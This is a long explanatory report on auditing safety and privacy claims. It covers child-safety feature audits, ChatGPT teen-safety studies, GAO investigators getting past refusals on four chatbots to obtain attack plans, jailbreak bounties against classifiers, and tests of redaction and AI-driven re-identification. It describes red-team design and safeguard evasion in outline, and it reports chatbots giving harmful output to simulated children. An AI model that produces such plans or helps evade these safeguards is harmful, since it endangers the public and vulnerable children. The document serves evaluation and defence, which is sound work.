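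The team rated a tool red if it was no longer available or if a tester could get round it in a realistic scenario with less than three minutes of effort. A yellow tool worked but had a serious limitation, such as being off by default or reducing harm without preventing it. A green tool worked as Meta described. The team rated 30 tools red (64%), nine yellow (19%) and eight green (17%).

The 64% is a share of all the tools Meta had announced, including nine red tools that the researchers could not trigger and that Meta appears to have discontinued. Without those nine, 21 of 38 tools are red, or 55%. Counting them is still reasonable for a test of Meta's claims, because Meta's page did not mark discontinued tools, so a parent reading it might rely on one that no longer existed.

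In 2026 the Cybersafety Research Center, run by New York University and Northeastern University, extended the approach to TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube as well as Instagram. The testing ran from December 2025 to June 2026, according to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?* (2026). In the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing*, the researchers explain that they checked whether each feature worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it. Only 35 of 86 features passed both tests.

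Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* breaks down the 51 failures. Nine were "missing", meaning the researchers could not trigger them even by following the company's instructions. Another 34 were "broken", meaning they failed at their purpose or were trivially easy to get round. Of these, 12 were also hard to reach. The other eight were only "buried", meaning they were too hard for an average child to find or set up.

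Published figures for the individual platforms disagree. Northeastern University's chart shows 20 failures on Instagram, 10 on YouTube, 12 on TikTok and eight on Snapchat, a total of 50. Duffy's percentages imply 19 on Instagram, 12 on YouTube and the same numbers for the other two, a total of 51. The chart is probably wrong, because Duffy's figures fit the statement in Engadget's *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims* that at least half the features failed on every platform.

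These percentages count features, not uses, so they aren't failure rates in the sense used for legal citations. A break reminder that teenagers ignore counts as much as a gap that lets strangers contact them. The ranking of platforms is also sensitive to single verdicts because the totals are small. Snapchat had only 11 features in the audit, so changing the verdict on one would move its score by nine percentage points.

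The audit did find protections that worked. Instagram makes new teen accounts private automatically. TikTok gives users under 13 a view-only version without search or messaging. Laura Edelson, who led the research, concluded that safe defaults and removing risky functions for the youngest users both work well.

### Whether "hard to find" counts as failure

The headline result depends partly on how the researchers treated features that work but that few children would find.

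| What counts as a failure | Features that fail | Share of 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Testers could not trigger it | 9 | 10% |
| The above, or it did not work or was trivially easy to get round | 43 | 50% |
| The above, or a child was unlikely to find it or set it up | 51 | 59% |

Whether a tool that users must find or switch on counts as working depends on the wording of the company's claim. If a company writes that teenagers *can* filter offensive comments, a filter four menus deep makes the claim true, though not very useful. If it writes that it *protects* teenagers from offensive comments, a filter that is off by default leaves most of them without the promised protection. A single rule for all 86 features can't reflect this difference, so a report should give totals both with and without such tools. The 2025 Instagram test handled this a little better by rating them yellow instead of red.

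Testers also need a way to measure "hard to find". Timing 20 teenagers as they look for the setting would be better than counting the taps from the home screen. This is one of the few parts of such an audit that real teenagers can do safely, because looking for a menu doesn't expose them to harmful material.

The phrase "easy to get round" raises a similar question. YouTube let a teen account dismiss a 60-minute limit on short videos with one tap, which the researchers counted as a failure. YouTube replied that parents can set limits their children can't dismiss. The audit did not cover parental controls, so its result applies to what a teenager gets without a parent's involvement and doesn't refute a claim about limits parents can set.

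### *Safety Not Found*

A newer study of ChatGPT found more alarming results, though its method is harder to judge. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) describes *Safety Not Found*, a report from November 2026. Researchers posing as children tested OpenAI's claims about alerts to parents, safeguards around self-harm and age-appropriate behaviour. They classed 41% of ChatGPT's responses as harmful, and 82% when they used simple techniques to get round its refusals. ChatGPT wrote a goodbye letter for a simulated 13-year-old, and parents almost never received an alert when a child appeared to be in crisis.

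Newsroom America attributes the report to the "Center for Countering Digital Harm". This is almost certainly the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online harms. The article describes *Fake Friend* as the group's own research, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate published it in 2025.

The method of that earlier study, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake friend* (2025), is clearer. Researchers created accounts for three 13-year-olds, with themes of mental health, eating disorders and substance abuse. They used a fixed list of 20 prompts for each account and recorded the conversations. They then repeated the prompts on a larger scale, and 638 of 1,200 responses (53%) were harmful, according to Education Week (2025). Those responses came from only 60 prompts, each repeated about 20 times, so the test covered far fewer situations than the total suggests.

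A fall from 53% to 41% doesn't show that ChatGPT became safer. Both tests would need to use the same prompts, the same kind of account and the same definition of "harmful", and Newsroom America's coverage of *Safety Not Found* includes none of these details. It also omits how long the parent and teen accounts had been linked. Readers need this detail to interpret the missing alerts, because OpenAI had disclosed the three-hour delay the month before.

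*Safety Not Found*, which reports that ChatGPT suggested ways to self-harm, also seems to conflict with Common Sense Media's assessment from only weeks earlier, which found that it generally did not. Different prompts, different definitions of harm or a change in the model could explain this. If accurate, the examples in *Safety Not Found* are enough to refute a claim that ChatGPT never gives a child such advice. The 41% comes from one set of prompts, so it doesn't measure how often teenagers encounter harmful answers.

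### Biased testers

Some testers have an interest in the result, and companies often object that their critics want them to fail. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, called for new legislation in its Instagram report, although Cybersecurity for Democracy did not help write that section. Heat Initiative, an advocacy group, supported the 2026 audit. Facebook disabled the accounts of Edelson and other Ad Observatory researchers in 2021. The centre behind *Safety Not Found* says its earlier research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI.

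Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from the makers of some of the products it tests, and ABC News reports that OpenAI is one of Common Sense Media's funders. The group also helped advise OpenAI on its 2025 parental controls, according to Consumer Reports. It let OpenAI check a draft of its ChatGPT assessment for factual errors but gave the company no control over the findings. The group rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s, the worst of its five ratings, which makes it hard to argue that the funding bought a lenient verdict. The money could still affect which products the group tests or how it words its recommendations, so readers need to know about it.

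Bias can influence which features a tester picks, how aggressive the test scripts are and how a scorer treats doubtful cases. It has less effect on simple observations. Whether an adult account can find a teenager's account and send it a friend request doesn't depend on the tester's opinion of Snapchat. New York Times reporters could still do both nearly a month after the researchers had reported the problem to the company. A label such as "harmful" depends much more on judgement, so a study that uses one should publish its transcripts and have people outside the organisation score a sample.

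The companies have an interest too. TikTok responded to the 2026 audit by saying an internal review had confirmed its features were working as intended. Outsiders can't weigh that review against the audit without seeing its tests and results.

### Unrealistic profiles

According to WORLD's *Instagram unsafe for teens by design, report says*, Meta said the 2025 Instagram test did not reflect how millions of parents and teenagers use its tools. Snap, which owns Snapchat, replied to the 2026 audit that researchers intentionally trying to bypass safeguards did not represent typical users. Whether such an objection succeeds depends on whom the feature is supposed to stop.

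Snapchat had advertised protections that help prevent strangers from finding teenagers' profiles and connecting with them. The user who matters for testing that claim is the stranger, who may be very determined. In the audit, adult accounts could find a teenager by searching for a username and then send a friend request. Neither step takes special skill, so Snap's objection is weak here. It would be stronger against a test of break reminders in which an adult tester only looked for ways to dismiss them.

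Bypassing a search filter isn't always deliberate evasion. Researchers got past several filters by misspelling a blocked term, which a company could call deliberate. But when they began typing "eating disorder" into Instagram from a child account, the app suggested misspellings that could avoid the restrictions. A teenager could reach the blocked material by accepting a suggestion, without meaning to evade the filter.

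Tests sometimes find a gap that may be dangerous but doesn't contradict the company's promise, as happened with Instagram. The researchers criticised Instagram because an adult could message a child freely once the child had written first, even if the child did not follow the adult. Meta's 2021 announcement, as Duffy describes it, said that adults could not *start* private conversations with teenagers who don't follow them. The audit found that this restriction worked, although it had not worked in March 2025 and Meta apparently fixed it later.

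### When a low share answers a claim

Meta made a different objection to a separate youth test of Instagram, saying that the posts the testers had flagged made up less than 0.3% of the content. That figure is useful against the claim that harmful posts fill teenagers' feeds. A low share could also support a claim that teen accounts show *less* sensitive material, but only if compared with the share on similar adult accounts.

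If a company makes an absolute promise that teenagers will not see a certain kind of post, one confirmed post refutes it, however small a share of all posts it makes up. Parents also can't tell from the share alone how often their child will see such a post. If 0.3% of posts are harmful, a teenager who scrolls through 300 posts a day sees almost one harmful post a day.

Averages also don't show how harmful posts are distributed among users. Suppose that 1,000 teenagers each view 1,000 posts, and 0.3% of what they see is harmful. Each teenager might see three harmful posts, or 100 of them might see 30 each while the rest see none. The second pattern is plausible because recommendation systems show people more of what they have already looked at. An average across all teenagers would not have revealed the case of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old who, according to Fairplay, saw more than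 2,000 disturbing posts on Instagram in the six months before she died in 2017.

Two weeks of testing on a handful of accounts can show that a protection has a gap, but not how many children it affects. Fairplay states that the Instagram test did not measure how often teenagers encounter harmful content, and suggests large user surveys to measure this.

A share of all content is the wrong measure for features that respond to emergencies. If one in 1,000 messages from teenagers disclosed a crisis, and a chatbot failed to offer help after a quarter of those, the company could truthfully report a problem with only 0.025% of messages. Parents need to know the share of crises in which the chatbot offered help or the alert arrived, and how long that took. Outsiders can estimate this with test accounts, but only the company has the logs for real teenagers, and it would still need people to judge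 which conversations were emergencies.

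## Adversarial tests of filters said to be unbypassable

A claim that nobody can bypass a filter applies even to people who are trying to. To test it, an auditor has to organise an attack and record it in enough detail for readers to judge how strong the attack was.

### Designing the attack

Suppose a company sells a homework chatbot to schools and advertises that "students cannot bypass our filter". This claim defines part of the threat model by naming students as the attackers. An auditor could start with testers who have a student's account, no special software and an hour after school. If a security consultant beats the filter after two weeks, the company can fairly reply that the consultant isn't a student. That reply would fail if the company had advertised that "nobody" can bypass the filter. An auditor with the resources for both tests should run them and report the results separately.

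The auditor should state each tester's experience, because "skilled testers" is too vague a description for a report. If possible, the auditor should also show what the testers can do, for example by having them attack a second system with a known weakness, without telling them which system that is. If they can't break the weak system, their failure to break the advertised filter is only weak evidence that it can't be bypassed.

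The budget covers working hours, money, accounts and any software that generates attacks. Four people working ten hours each use 40 hours, and time spent reading and planning counts too. The budget should fit the threat model, so a test of what a casual amateur can do shouldn't include a month of professional work.

The auditor next has to define what counts as getting past the filter. Anyone can judge whether a chatbot has sworn at a user, but judging technical advice on a dangerous subject takes specialists, because a fluent answer can be wrong. The specialists shouldn't know which product gave the answer. The auditor should also test with the mildest content the claim covers. If a company says its filter blocks both insults and weapons advice without exception, one insult that gets through refutes the claim, and nobody has to handle weapons advice. The test should also include some harmless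 requests, to detect a filter that blocks everything.

A stopping rule sets when the attack ends, whether or not it has succeeded. Without one, testers can keep trying until something works and then report only the successful attempt. The rule also makes a failed attack worth publishing, because readers know how much effort went into it.

Private disclosure to the company comes first here too, and the published version gives the threat model, hours and outcome without the method.

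### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

Senator Maggie Hassan asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, to describe how people could use commercial AI tools maliciously. In spring 2026, its investigators tried to get attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the developers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 16 October and released on 18 November, reports that they succeeded with all four.

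The investigators used usage statistics to pick the four most-used platforms as of April 2026. They worked with experts to choose two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They assigned two platforms to each scenario at random, so nobody could give a platform the scenario it seemed most likely to fail. They published the results under randomly assigned letters instead of the platforms' names. They ran the experiment once on each platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

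*AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a commentary by Brinsa (2026), describes more of the design. The investigators used individual accounts and posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They started on free plans and later paid for higher usage limits on Claude, Gemini and Grok. Their rule was to end a test once the platform had produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. They began with prewritten prompts from published sources, which failed on all four platforms, and then improvised.

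The safeguards on all four platforms responded by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts. The investigators got around them each time with what GAO calls common techniques, and had a plan from each platform in under 12 hours. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the covert account after testing ended and that two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day. GAO could not tell whether those deletions were safeguards or errors.

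The testers posed as novices but were professional investigators with access to published research and expert advice. GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience, so a real novice might take much longer than 12 hours, or give up.

### How the investigators judged success

GAO, as quoted by Brinsa, defined information as viable if someone could probably carry out a plan based on it. The investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a director at an association of electric companies and visited some of the suggested locations. GAO director Kevin Walsh said the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and the grid attack would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

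This is much stronger evidence than a tester's impression that an answer looks dangerous, but it is incomplete. The investigators built nothing, and for reasons of safety and time they could not verify every step. They also found mistakes. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one platform put roads in the wrong place and another proposed a date on which the venue had no event. Someone relying on the plans would have had to notice and correct such errors.

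GAO also concluded that its investigators could have caused "grave harm" if they had been malicious and carried out the plans. The expert checks support the technical part of that conclusion, but they don't establish that an attacker would have completed the preparations without making a mistake or being arrested.

### The companies' replies

All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the tests. Google pointed out that the investigators had used earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged "the work that remains". SpaceXAI, the part of SpaceX that makes Grok, said it works to improve safety with each release.

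According to Brinsa, SpaceXAI also wrote that it has "unique moderation policies" for registered, paying account holders in the United States. GAO used paid accounts to get its output from Grok, so a free or foreign account might have produced a different result.

According to Mascaro, Anthropic accepted that persistent testers can extract harmful material by lying about why they want it. Mascaro also reports that the company said it took the finding seriously but told GAO it could not verify the results. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with companies that asked. Offering every company its own complete transcripts, without waiting for a request, would make it harder to dismiss a result as unverifiable.

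Brinsa reports that OpenAI examined its transcripts and found that three of 325 ChatGPT responses (0.9%) fell short of its current policy. GAO's investigators had nevertheless obtained a plan they judged viable. The two results are compatible because OpenAI counted individual responses, while GAO tested whether a person who kept going for hours would end up with a plan, which may take only a few responses that fall short of the policy.

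Another possibility is that much of the plan consisted of answers that OpenAI's policy would allow individually. A filter that judges each answer separately could then work as intended and still let the plan through. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the transcripts, which GAO has good reason not to publish.

FedScoop describes a similar exchange with a company it doesn't name. The company's representatives said that, of more than 300 GAO prompts, a third had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to redirections towards something less harmful. Walsh replied that the investigators had still got the information they wanted.

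### What one success per platform proves

GAO's result would refute a claim that the safeguards on any one of the four products, as they stood in spring 2026, could not be bypassed. The companies made no such claim in their letters, and Anthropic wrote that it designs safeguards "on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated". Given this result, a small deployer that builds on one of these models and advertises an unbypassable filter would need unusually good evidence. But the deployer's additions might stop what the platform let through, so an auditor would still have to test the finished product.

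One success gives very little information about how often such an attack would work. Suppose a similar team, given the same 24 hours, would succeed against a platform with probability p. Even if p were only 5%, one attempt in twenty would succeed, so at 95% confidence a single success rules out only values of p below 5%. If all four platforms had the same p, four successes in a row would have probability p⁴, and setting that equal to 0.05 gives a lower limit of about 47%. But nobody has shown that the four are equally hard to beat. Neither figure measures the share of prompts or users for which a safeguard fails.

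The tests can't rank the platforms either. Each platform faced one scenario once, so a difference between two of them could come from the scenario, the investigators' improvisation or luck. FedScoop reports that Anthropic disputed the comparison between models, and the objection is sound against anyone who uses the results to rank them. A comparison would need several teams to attack every platform in both scenarios, in random order because testers learn from one attack to the next.

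The tests also do not measure how much danger the chatbots added. GAO says the information was not new, but the platforms assembled it within hours rather than weeks or months. Saving that much time could matter a great deal, but none of the four tests included a comparison team working without a chatbot. To measure the difference, researchers could randomly assign people of similar skill to use either a chatbot or only a search engine, then have experts score the plans without knowing which group wrote them. Such a trial would need close supervision, and much of it could never be published.

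Hassan, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January and plans hearings on AI risks, said the report showed that the threat is "no longer theoretical". The tests support this claim only as it applies to obtaining a plan. No test of a filter can measure how many people are willing to carry out an attack and lack only the plan.

### Measuring effort

A single successful bypass disproves the claim that nobody can bypass a filter. If the company then makes the filter a hundred times harder to beat, the filter still fails the test as long as somebody can beat it. Auditors can compare versions by measuring how many hours a team needs to bypass each one, since that number rises as the filter improves.

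A simple way to estimate the time needed to bypass a filter is to divide the total hours testers spent, including those who failed, by the number of successes. Suppose ten teams have 40 hours each. Four succeed, after 6, 15, 22 and 31 hours, and six run out of time. The successful teams spent 74 hours and the others 240, so the estimate is 314 ÷ 4, or about 79 hours per success. An auditor who averaged only the successful teams' times would get 18.5 hours and make the filter look about four times weaker.

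This estimate assumes that each hour of work is equally likely to succeed. But testers learn as they go and can run out of ideas, so the report should list every team's time. If no team succeeds, the arithmetic for a clean sample also applies here, with hours in place of cases. For example, 3,000 hours without a success suggest that testers of that kind need at least 1,000 hours on average to succeed.

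Finding a way past a filter can also take much more work than reusing it. If a team needs 900 hours to find a method and then posts it online, the next person may need five minutes. An auditor should report both times, along with how long the company took to block the method. A filter that is slow to break gives useful protection if the company repairs it quickly, but if repairs take months, it protects users only until the first successful method becomes public.

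Estimates of the effort needed to bypass a filter also go out of date. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) reports that attackers keep finding new methods, that safeguards take continuous work and significant resources to maintain, and that developers' incentives favour performance over security. GAO's figure of 12 hours is an upper limit for one kind of tester at one point in time. A new team working under the same stopping rule could check the companies' assurances that they have improved since then, although retesting after a fix has its own pitfalls.

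### A public bounty

Bounty programmes pay outsiders who beat a safeguard, and they can fund far more hours of attack than most auditors can afford. Anthropic has run one for its "constitutional classifiers", separate models that screen users' messages to Claude and Claude's replies. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that in the first round, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, and none found one method that worked on all of the forbidden questions. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests, which makes that result less impressive.

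In February 2025 Anthropic opened a revised version to the public for about a week. 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the challenge, and four of them got through all eight levels, or roughly one for every 925 hours of attempts.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a follow-up paper from Anthropic, describes a newer system that testers attacked for more than 1,700 hours. No attack got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. That is too few hours to be sure the newer system is harder to break. At the earlier rate of one success per 925 hours, 1,700 hours would produce about 1.8 successes on average, and none about one time in six. The comparison is also rough because the testers and the criteria for success differed between the rounds.

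The bounty covered a narrow field of dangerous knowledge and required success on every level, whereas GAO's investigators needed one viable plan on a different subject. The difference between 925 hours and GAO's 12 therefore doesn't show that one filter is nearly eighty times stronger than the other.

Bounties have weaknesses as evidence. The company writes the rules, judges the entries and decides what to publish. Total hours are an estimate, and they combine people who tried for ten minutes with people who worked all week. Participants may share ideas, so their attempts aren't independent. Someone with a valuable method might also prefer to keep it. A company can reduce these doubts by letting an outside judge decide which entries succeeded and by publishing the distribution of hours as well as the total. (Participants need written permission for the attack, which safe-harbour terms can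 provide.)

### The theoretical limits of separate filters

A bounty can show only that a filter withstood the people who tried to break it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines mathematically whether a filter could withstand every attacker.

The paper considers a filter that is separate from the model and has much less computing power. Companies build filters like this because one as large as the model would make every request much more expensive. The paper proves that for some models, no such filter can work on prompts, because someone can easily write harmful prompts that the filter can't distinguish from harmless ones. It also identifies a setting in which filtering the model's output is computationally infeasible.

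Both results rest on cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve with limited computing power. Much of internet security depends on assumptions of this kind. The paper concludes that filters outside a model can't by themselves make it safe, and that a system's judgement can't be separated from its intelligence.

The proof establishes that such models exist, but it doesn't identify a working attack on a particular chatbot or show how many hours an attacker would need. A company could avoid the proof's assumptions by giving the filter as much computing power as the model or by letting it read the model's internal activity, though both options have drawbacks. The newer Anthropic system does some of the latter, so this proof doesn't apply to it, but that doesn't prove the system is secure.

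The theorem gives auditors reason to doubt a company's claim that a small, separate filter "cannot" be bypassed. Testing the filter is still worthwhile, because one that fails in theory might take a skilled team a month to beat.

### The case for layered safeguards

Anthropic told GAO that it layers protections to make misuse less likely. If three safeguards each stop 90% of attempts and fail independently, one attempt in a thousand gets past all three. But if they all miss the same attempts, one in ten gets through, the same as with a single safeguard.

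Brinsa makes this objection to the platforms GAO tested, arguing that layers help only if they check different things. An auditor can look for signs of this overlap by recording which safeguard stopped each failed attempt. If attempts that get past the first safeguard nearly always get past the others, the company effectively has fewer layers than it advertises.

Closing accounts is a different kind of layer, because it limits how many times an attacker can try. If one attempt in a thousand gets past a filter, an attacker who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. If each failed attempt also carries a 2% chance that the company closes the account, the attacker's chance of succeeding before that happens falls to about 5%. The attacker can open another account, but that takes time and perhaps money, and leaves more traces for the company to find.

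Suspending an account can only keep a plan from an attacker who doesn't have it yet. The company that closed GAO's account did so after the testing had finished, when the investigators already had the plan. With a real attacker, the company might still have had time to alert the police.

A filter that determined people can bypass still reduces harm if many would-be attackers give up easily. GAO's investigators met refusals on every platform and kept trying because that was their job. Someone acting on an impulse might have stopped at the first refusal. Nobody knows how many people stop there, and the companies are best placed to find out because they hold the logs. They could publish the share of users who try again after a refusal on a dangerous subject, and how many of those eventually get an answer.

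## Checking claims of complete redaction and deletion

Hospitals that want to share patient notes and courts that publish filings can buy software that first removes names and other personal details. A vendor that advertises complete redaction is making a zero-error claim. Testers can write the documents themselves, so they know exactly what the software should remove, an advantage they lack with legal citations.

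### Planting identifiers

The tester starts by inventing people and writing documents about them in the format the product is meant for. Invented documents are less realistic than real records, but uploading real records to an unproven service could expose the people in them. The documents should include hard cases, such as a surname that is also an ordinary word, a phone number written out in words, an account number split across two lines and a name in a scanned letterhead. They also need ordinary words and numbers that the tool should leave alone.

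The tester then runs the documents through the service from a customer account and counts what survives. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026), which compares four redaction designs, measures the share of planted identifiers the tool caught (1 − L/P, if L of P survive) and the share of useful terms it kept (K/B, if K of B survive). The paper finds survivors by searching for each identifier as a whole word. That search would find "Okonkwo" in a sentence but miss it in "jokonkwo@example.com", so people also need to read some of the output. A third measure is the share of documents in which any planted identifier survived, which matters most to whoever publishes them.

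A redacted file can still contain names that no longer show on the page. Some tools draw a black rectangle over a name but leave the text underneath, where anyone can copy it. Names can also remain in file properties, comments, tracked changes or the invisible layer of machine-read text behind a scanned page. The tester should extract the text from all of these places and search it for the planted identifiers. Searching the raw file can miss them because PDF and Word files usually compress their contents.

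The last step is to check whether the remaining details could still identify anyone. Privacy specialists call this a motivated intruder test, in which a competent outsider with ordinary resources tries to identify the people in the data. An intruder can't find invented people on the web, so the tester can either write a fictional staff directory for the intruder to search or recruit volunteers who agree to let strangers try to identify them.

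How a tool marks its removals also slightly affects whether the removed values can be guessed. In a 100-query trial in *SurrogateShield* (2026), a language model correctly guessed 1.53% of the values behind visible placeholders. It recovered none when the software had replaced the originals with realistic false values.

### Why catching 99% is not enough

If a tool catches 99% of identifiers and each document holds 20, the chance that it catches all 20 in a document is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Out of 10,000 documents, about 1,800 would leak at least one identifier.

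For 99.9% of documents to have no missed identifiers, the share of identifiers caught, q, must satisfy q²⁰ = 0.999. That makes q about 99.995%, or one miss in 20,000 identifiers. The table shows how many of 10,000 documents would have at least one missed identifier at other rates.

| Identifiers caught | 5 per document | 20 per document | 100 per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2,262 | 6,415 | 9,941 |
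| 99% | 490 | 1,821 | 6,340 |
| 99.9% | 50 | 198 | 952 |
| 99.995% | 2 or 3 | 10 | 50 |

These figures assume that the tool misses each identifier independently and with the same probability. In practice, misses cluster in fewer documents, because a tool that doesn't recognise an unusual surname will probably miss it every time it appears. At 99%, the tool misses about 2,000 of the 200,000 identifiers in 10,000 documents. Those misses could be in as few as 100 documents, if the tool missed every identifier in each, or as many as 2,000, if it missed only one in each. The estimate of 1,800, which assumes independence, is therefore near the top of the possible range. A vendor that disputes this estimate can publish the share of documents that leaked in its own tests.

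*A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026) gives a practical benchmark of finding about 95% of direct identifiers, such as names, in clinical notes. Its risk model requires 97.6% for the anonymised search data it examines, assuming that an intruder has to verify matches against imperfect records. Such a model can justify releasing data, but it can't support a claim that the tool removes every identifier.

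### Measured error rates

Error rates vary widely between tools and between kinds of identifier. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested four detectors on 1,773 documents that people had annotated. Presidio, a Microsoft toolkit, found 97% of the documents containing a US Social Security number. Google's detector found 93%, Amazon's 77% and the one in Microsoft's Azure service 70%. Social Security numbers have a fixed format, so they should be among the easier targets. The study recorded eleven kinds of sensitive information, seven of which none of the tools could detect. A vendor's list of supported identifiers is worth reading before any test, because a tool will miss every identifier of a kind it doesn't look for.

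Presidio did worse on names in another setting. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) examined tutoring transcripts that the data provider had already redacted with Presidio, and found 201 messages that still contained identifiers, mostly names. The tool had also removed much by mistake. More than 90% of the items it had labelled as phone numbers were not phone numbers, which is unsurprising in conversations full of arithmetic.

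Language models also make mistakes. *REDACT* (2026) tested them on records in 25 languages. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an F1 score of 0.636. F1 accounts for both misses and false alarms, and a perfect tool would score 1. Newer models may do better.

The highest published leak rate comes from scanned pages. *LeakageBench* (Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov, 2026) tested commercial and open tools on 500 pages of business documents. A page counted as leaking if a tool missed even one name, contact detail or lookup key, such as a policy number. The two best systems, Amazon's detector and GPT-5.5 with a tool for cropping and enlarging images, leaked on 96.8% of the pages that had such identifiers.

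That figure overstates how much a reader could see. The researchers counted a redaction as a success only if the area shared by the tool's box and the true box was at least 0.75 of the total area the two covered. A black box twice the size of a name, covering it completely, would score only 0.5 and count as a leak. For GPT-5.5 with the image tool, nearly 99% of the "leaked" identifiers had a box that overlapped them, and only about 23 of 2,549 had no box on them. Some of the overlapping boxes may have hidden the identifier, and others may have left half of it showing. To test a redaction claim, a tester should check whether a person can read the identifier on the finished page.

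In the same study, Amazon's text-recognition software failed to read 14.6% of the names, contact details and lookup keys, a result that doesn't depend on the boxes. No detector that works from the recognised text can find an identifier that is missing from it.

### The Epstein files

In 2026 the US government published files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein with some details blacked out. A lawsuit accuses the Justice Department of publishing identifying information about more than 100 survivors, according to Law360's *DOJ Says Revealing Epstein Survivor IDs Wasn't Intentional*. The department has asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that the disclosure wasn't wilful. Raw Story's *FBI security scare as it reveals own staff 'inadvertently' named* (2026), citing a document that the FBI released in November, reports that the bureau also published the names of its own personnel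 by mistake.

The release also seems to have removed too much. Lawmakers from both parties who read the unredacted files said the department had wrongly blacked out some portions, according to ABC News' *Lawmakers who reviewed unredacted Epstein files blast DOJ over blacked-out names* (2026). This case shows that a release that hides too much can still expose the people it was supposed to protect, so a test needs to count both missed and unnecessary redactions. The case doesn't measure the error rate of any software.

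### Identifying people after their names are gone

Removing names doesn't make a document anonymous, because a combination of ordinary details can identify someone. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that ZIP code, gender and date of birth together single out about 87% of the US population. Over 80 years there are about 58,000 combinations of gender and birth date, so in a ZIP code with 10,000 residents, most people have a combination that no one else there shares.

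Matching used to take specialist work, particularly with free text. An AI agent can now read an interview, search the web and suggest a name. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) measured how often this succeeds. The researchers found 822 people who had described themselves on Reddit and linked to public pages about their work, and had a language model write a realistic interview with each. After removing the names, they asked 15 configurations of AI models to identify the speakers. Most could search the web, but the researchers removed results from the Reddit forum they had drawn the people from.

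The five best configurations each identified 47% to 48% of the speakers. Three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% without web search, from what they had learned in training. An attacker could use the models' confidence to judge which names were likely to be right. For six of the configurations, 18% to 45% of all suggested names were right, compared with 89% to 97% of those suggested with high confidence.

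The researchers then masked other named entities. On a sample of interviews that the models had identified before, at least one model still succeeded 85.3% of the time. The sample excluded everyone the models had already failed to find, so this doesn't mean that 85% of people in redacted documents are identifiable. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones worked better, halving the models' average accuracy.

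The speakers were also unusually easy to find, since all of them had public pages about their work. Match rates on real interviews are lower. Anthropic published 1,250 anonymised interviews with professionals in December 2025, and Wen and Li verified matches for 43 (3.4%). The risk was greater for people who described distinctive work. Li had earlier identified 6 of 24 participants who mentioned specific research projects, and another team identified 9 of 33 scientists. The true rates may be higher, because the dataset has no answer key and the researchers counted only matches they could confirm.

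A redacted document that passes a re-identification test today can fail the same test later, when someone publishes a matching detail elsewhere or a better model comes out. A vendor can promise that its tool removed certain kinds of identifier from a file, but it has little basis for promising that nobody will ever identify the person.

### What US health-privacy rules require

The Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, gives hospitals and insurers two ways to de-identify records. One, called Safe Harbor, requires the organisation to remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, phone numbers, email addresses, record numbers and full-face photographs. This applies to identifiers of the patient and of the patient's relatives, employers and household members. Dates can keep only the year, and ages over 89 must be combined into a single group. Places smaller than a state must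 be removed, although the first three digits of a ZIP code can stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone.

The other way is expert determination. A qualified expert applies accepted statistical methods, concludes that the risk of identification is very small, and documents the analysis. The expert has to consider what other information the recipient could combine with the records, which now includes anything an AI agent can find on the web.

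Neither HIPAA standard supports a claim of zero risk. Safe Harbor doesn't allow a 1% miss rate, so a note doesn't meet it if software left one patient's name in. But a note with all 18 kinds of identifier removed can still describe a rare illness, a large family and an unusual accident that local readers would recognise. Expert determination deals with such combinations directly, but accepts a small risk. A vendor that advertises "HIPAA-compliant" redaction should therefore state which method it used and, if it was expert determination, who made the determination. HIPAA doesn't cover most chatbots that people choose to use themselves, even when they type in their medical history.

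### Testing deletion and training claims from outside

A tester can check a redacted file by opening it, but can't inspect a company's servers to see whether a chat is gone. Promises such as "we delete your data" or "we never train on it" are claims about a company's internal processes, so outsiders have to look for traces that a broken promise might leave.

A tester can plant a record and check whether it resurfaces. The simplest record is an email address given to only one company. If another business sends advertising to it, the address has probably leaked or been sold. To test a claim about training, the tester can put random text into chats and check whether a later model reproduces it, since language models memorise some of their training data. If a model completes a random 12-digit number that exists nowhere else, the match is very unlikely to be chance.

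In a more sensitive test, the tester writes 100 pairs of similar random sentences, tosses a coin to choose one from each pair, and pastes only the chosen ones into chats. After the company releases a new model, the tester checks which sentence in each pair the model assigns a higher probability. This requires a developer interface that reveals those probabilities. If the company didn't train on the chats, the pasted sentence should have the higher probability in about 50 pairs. A result of 65 or more would happen by chance less than once in 500 tests.

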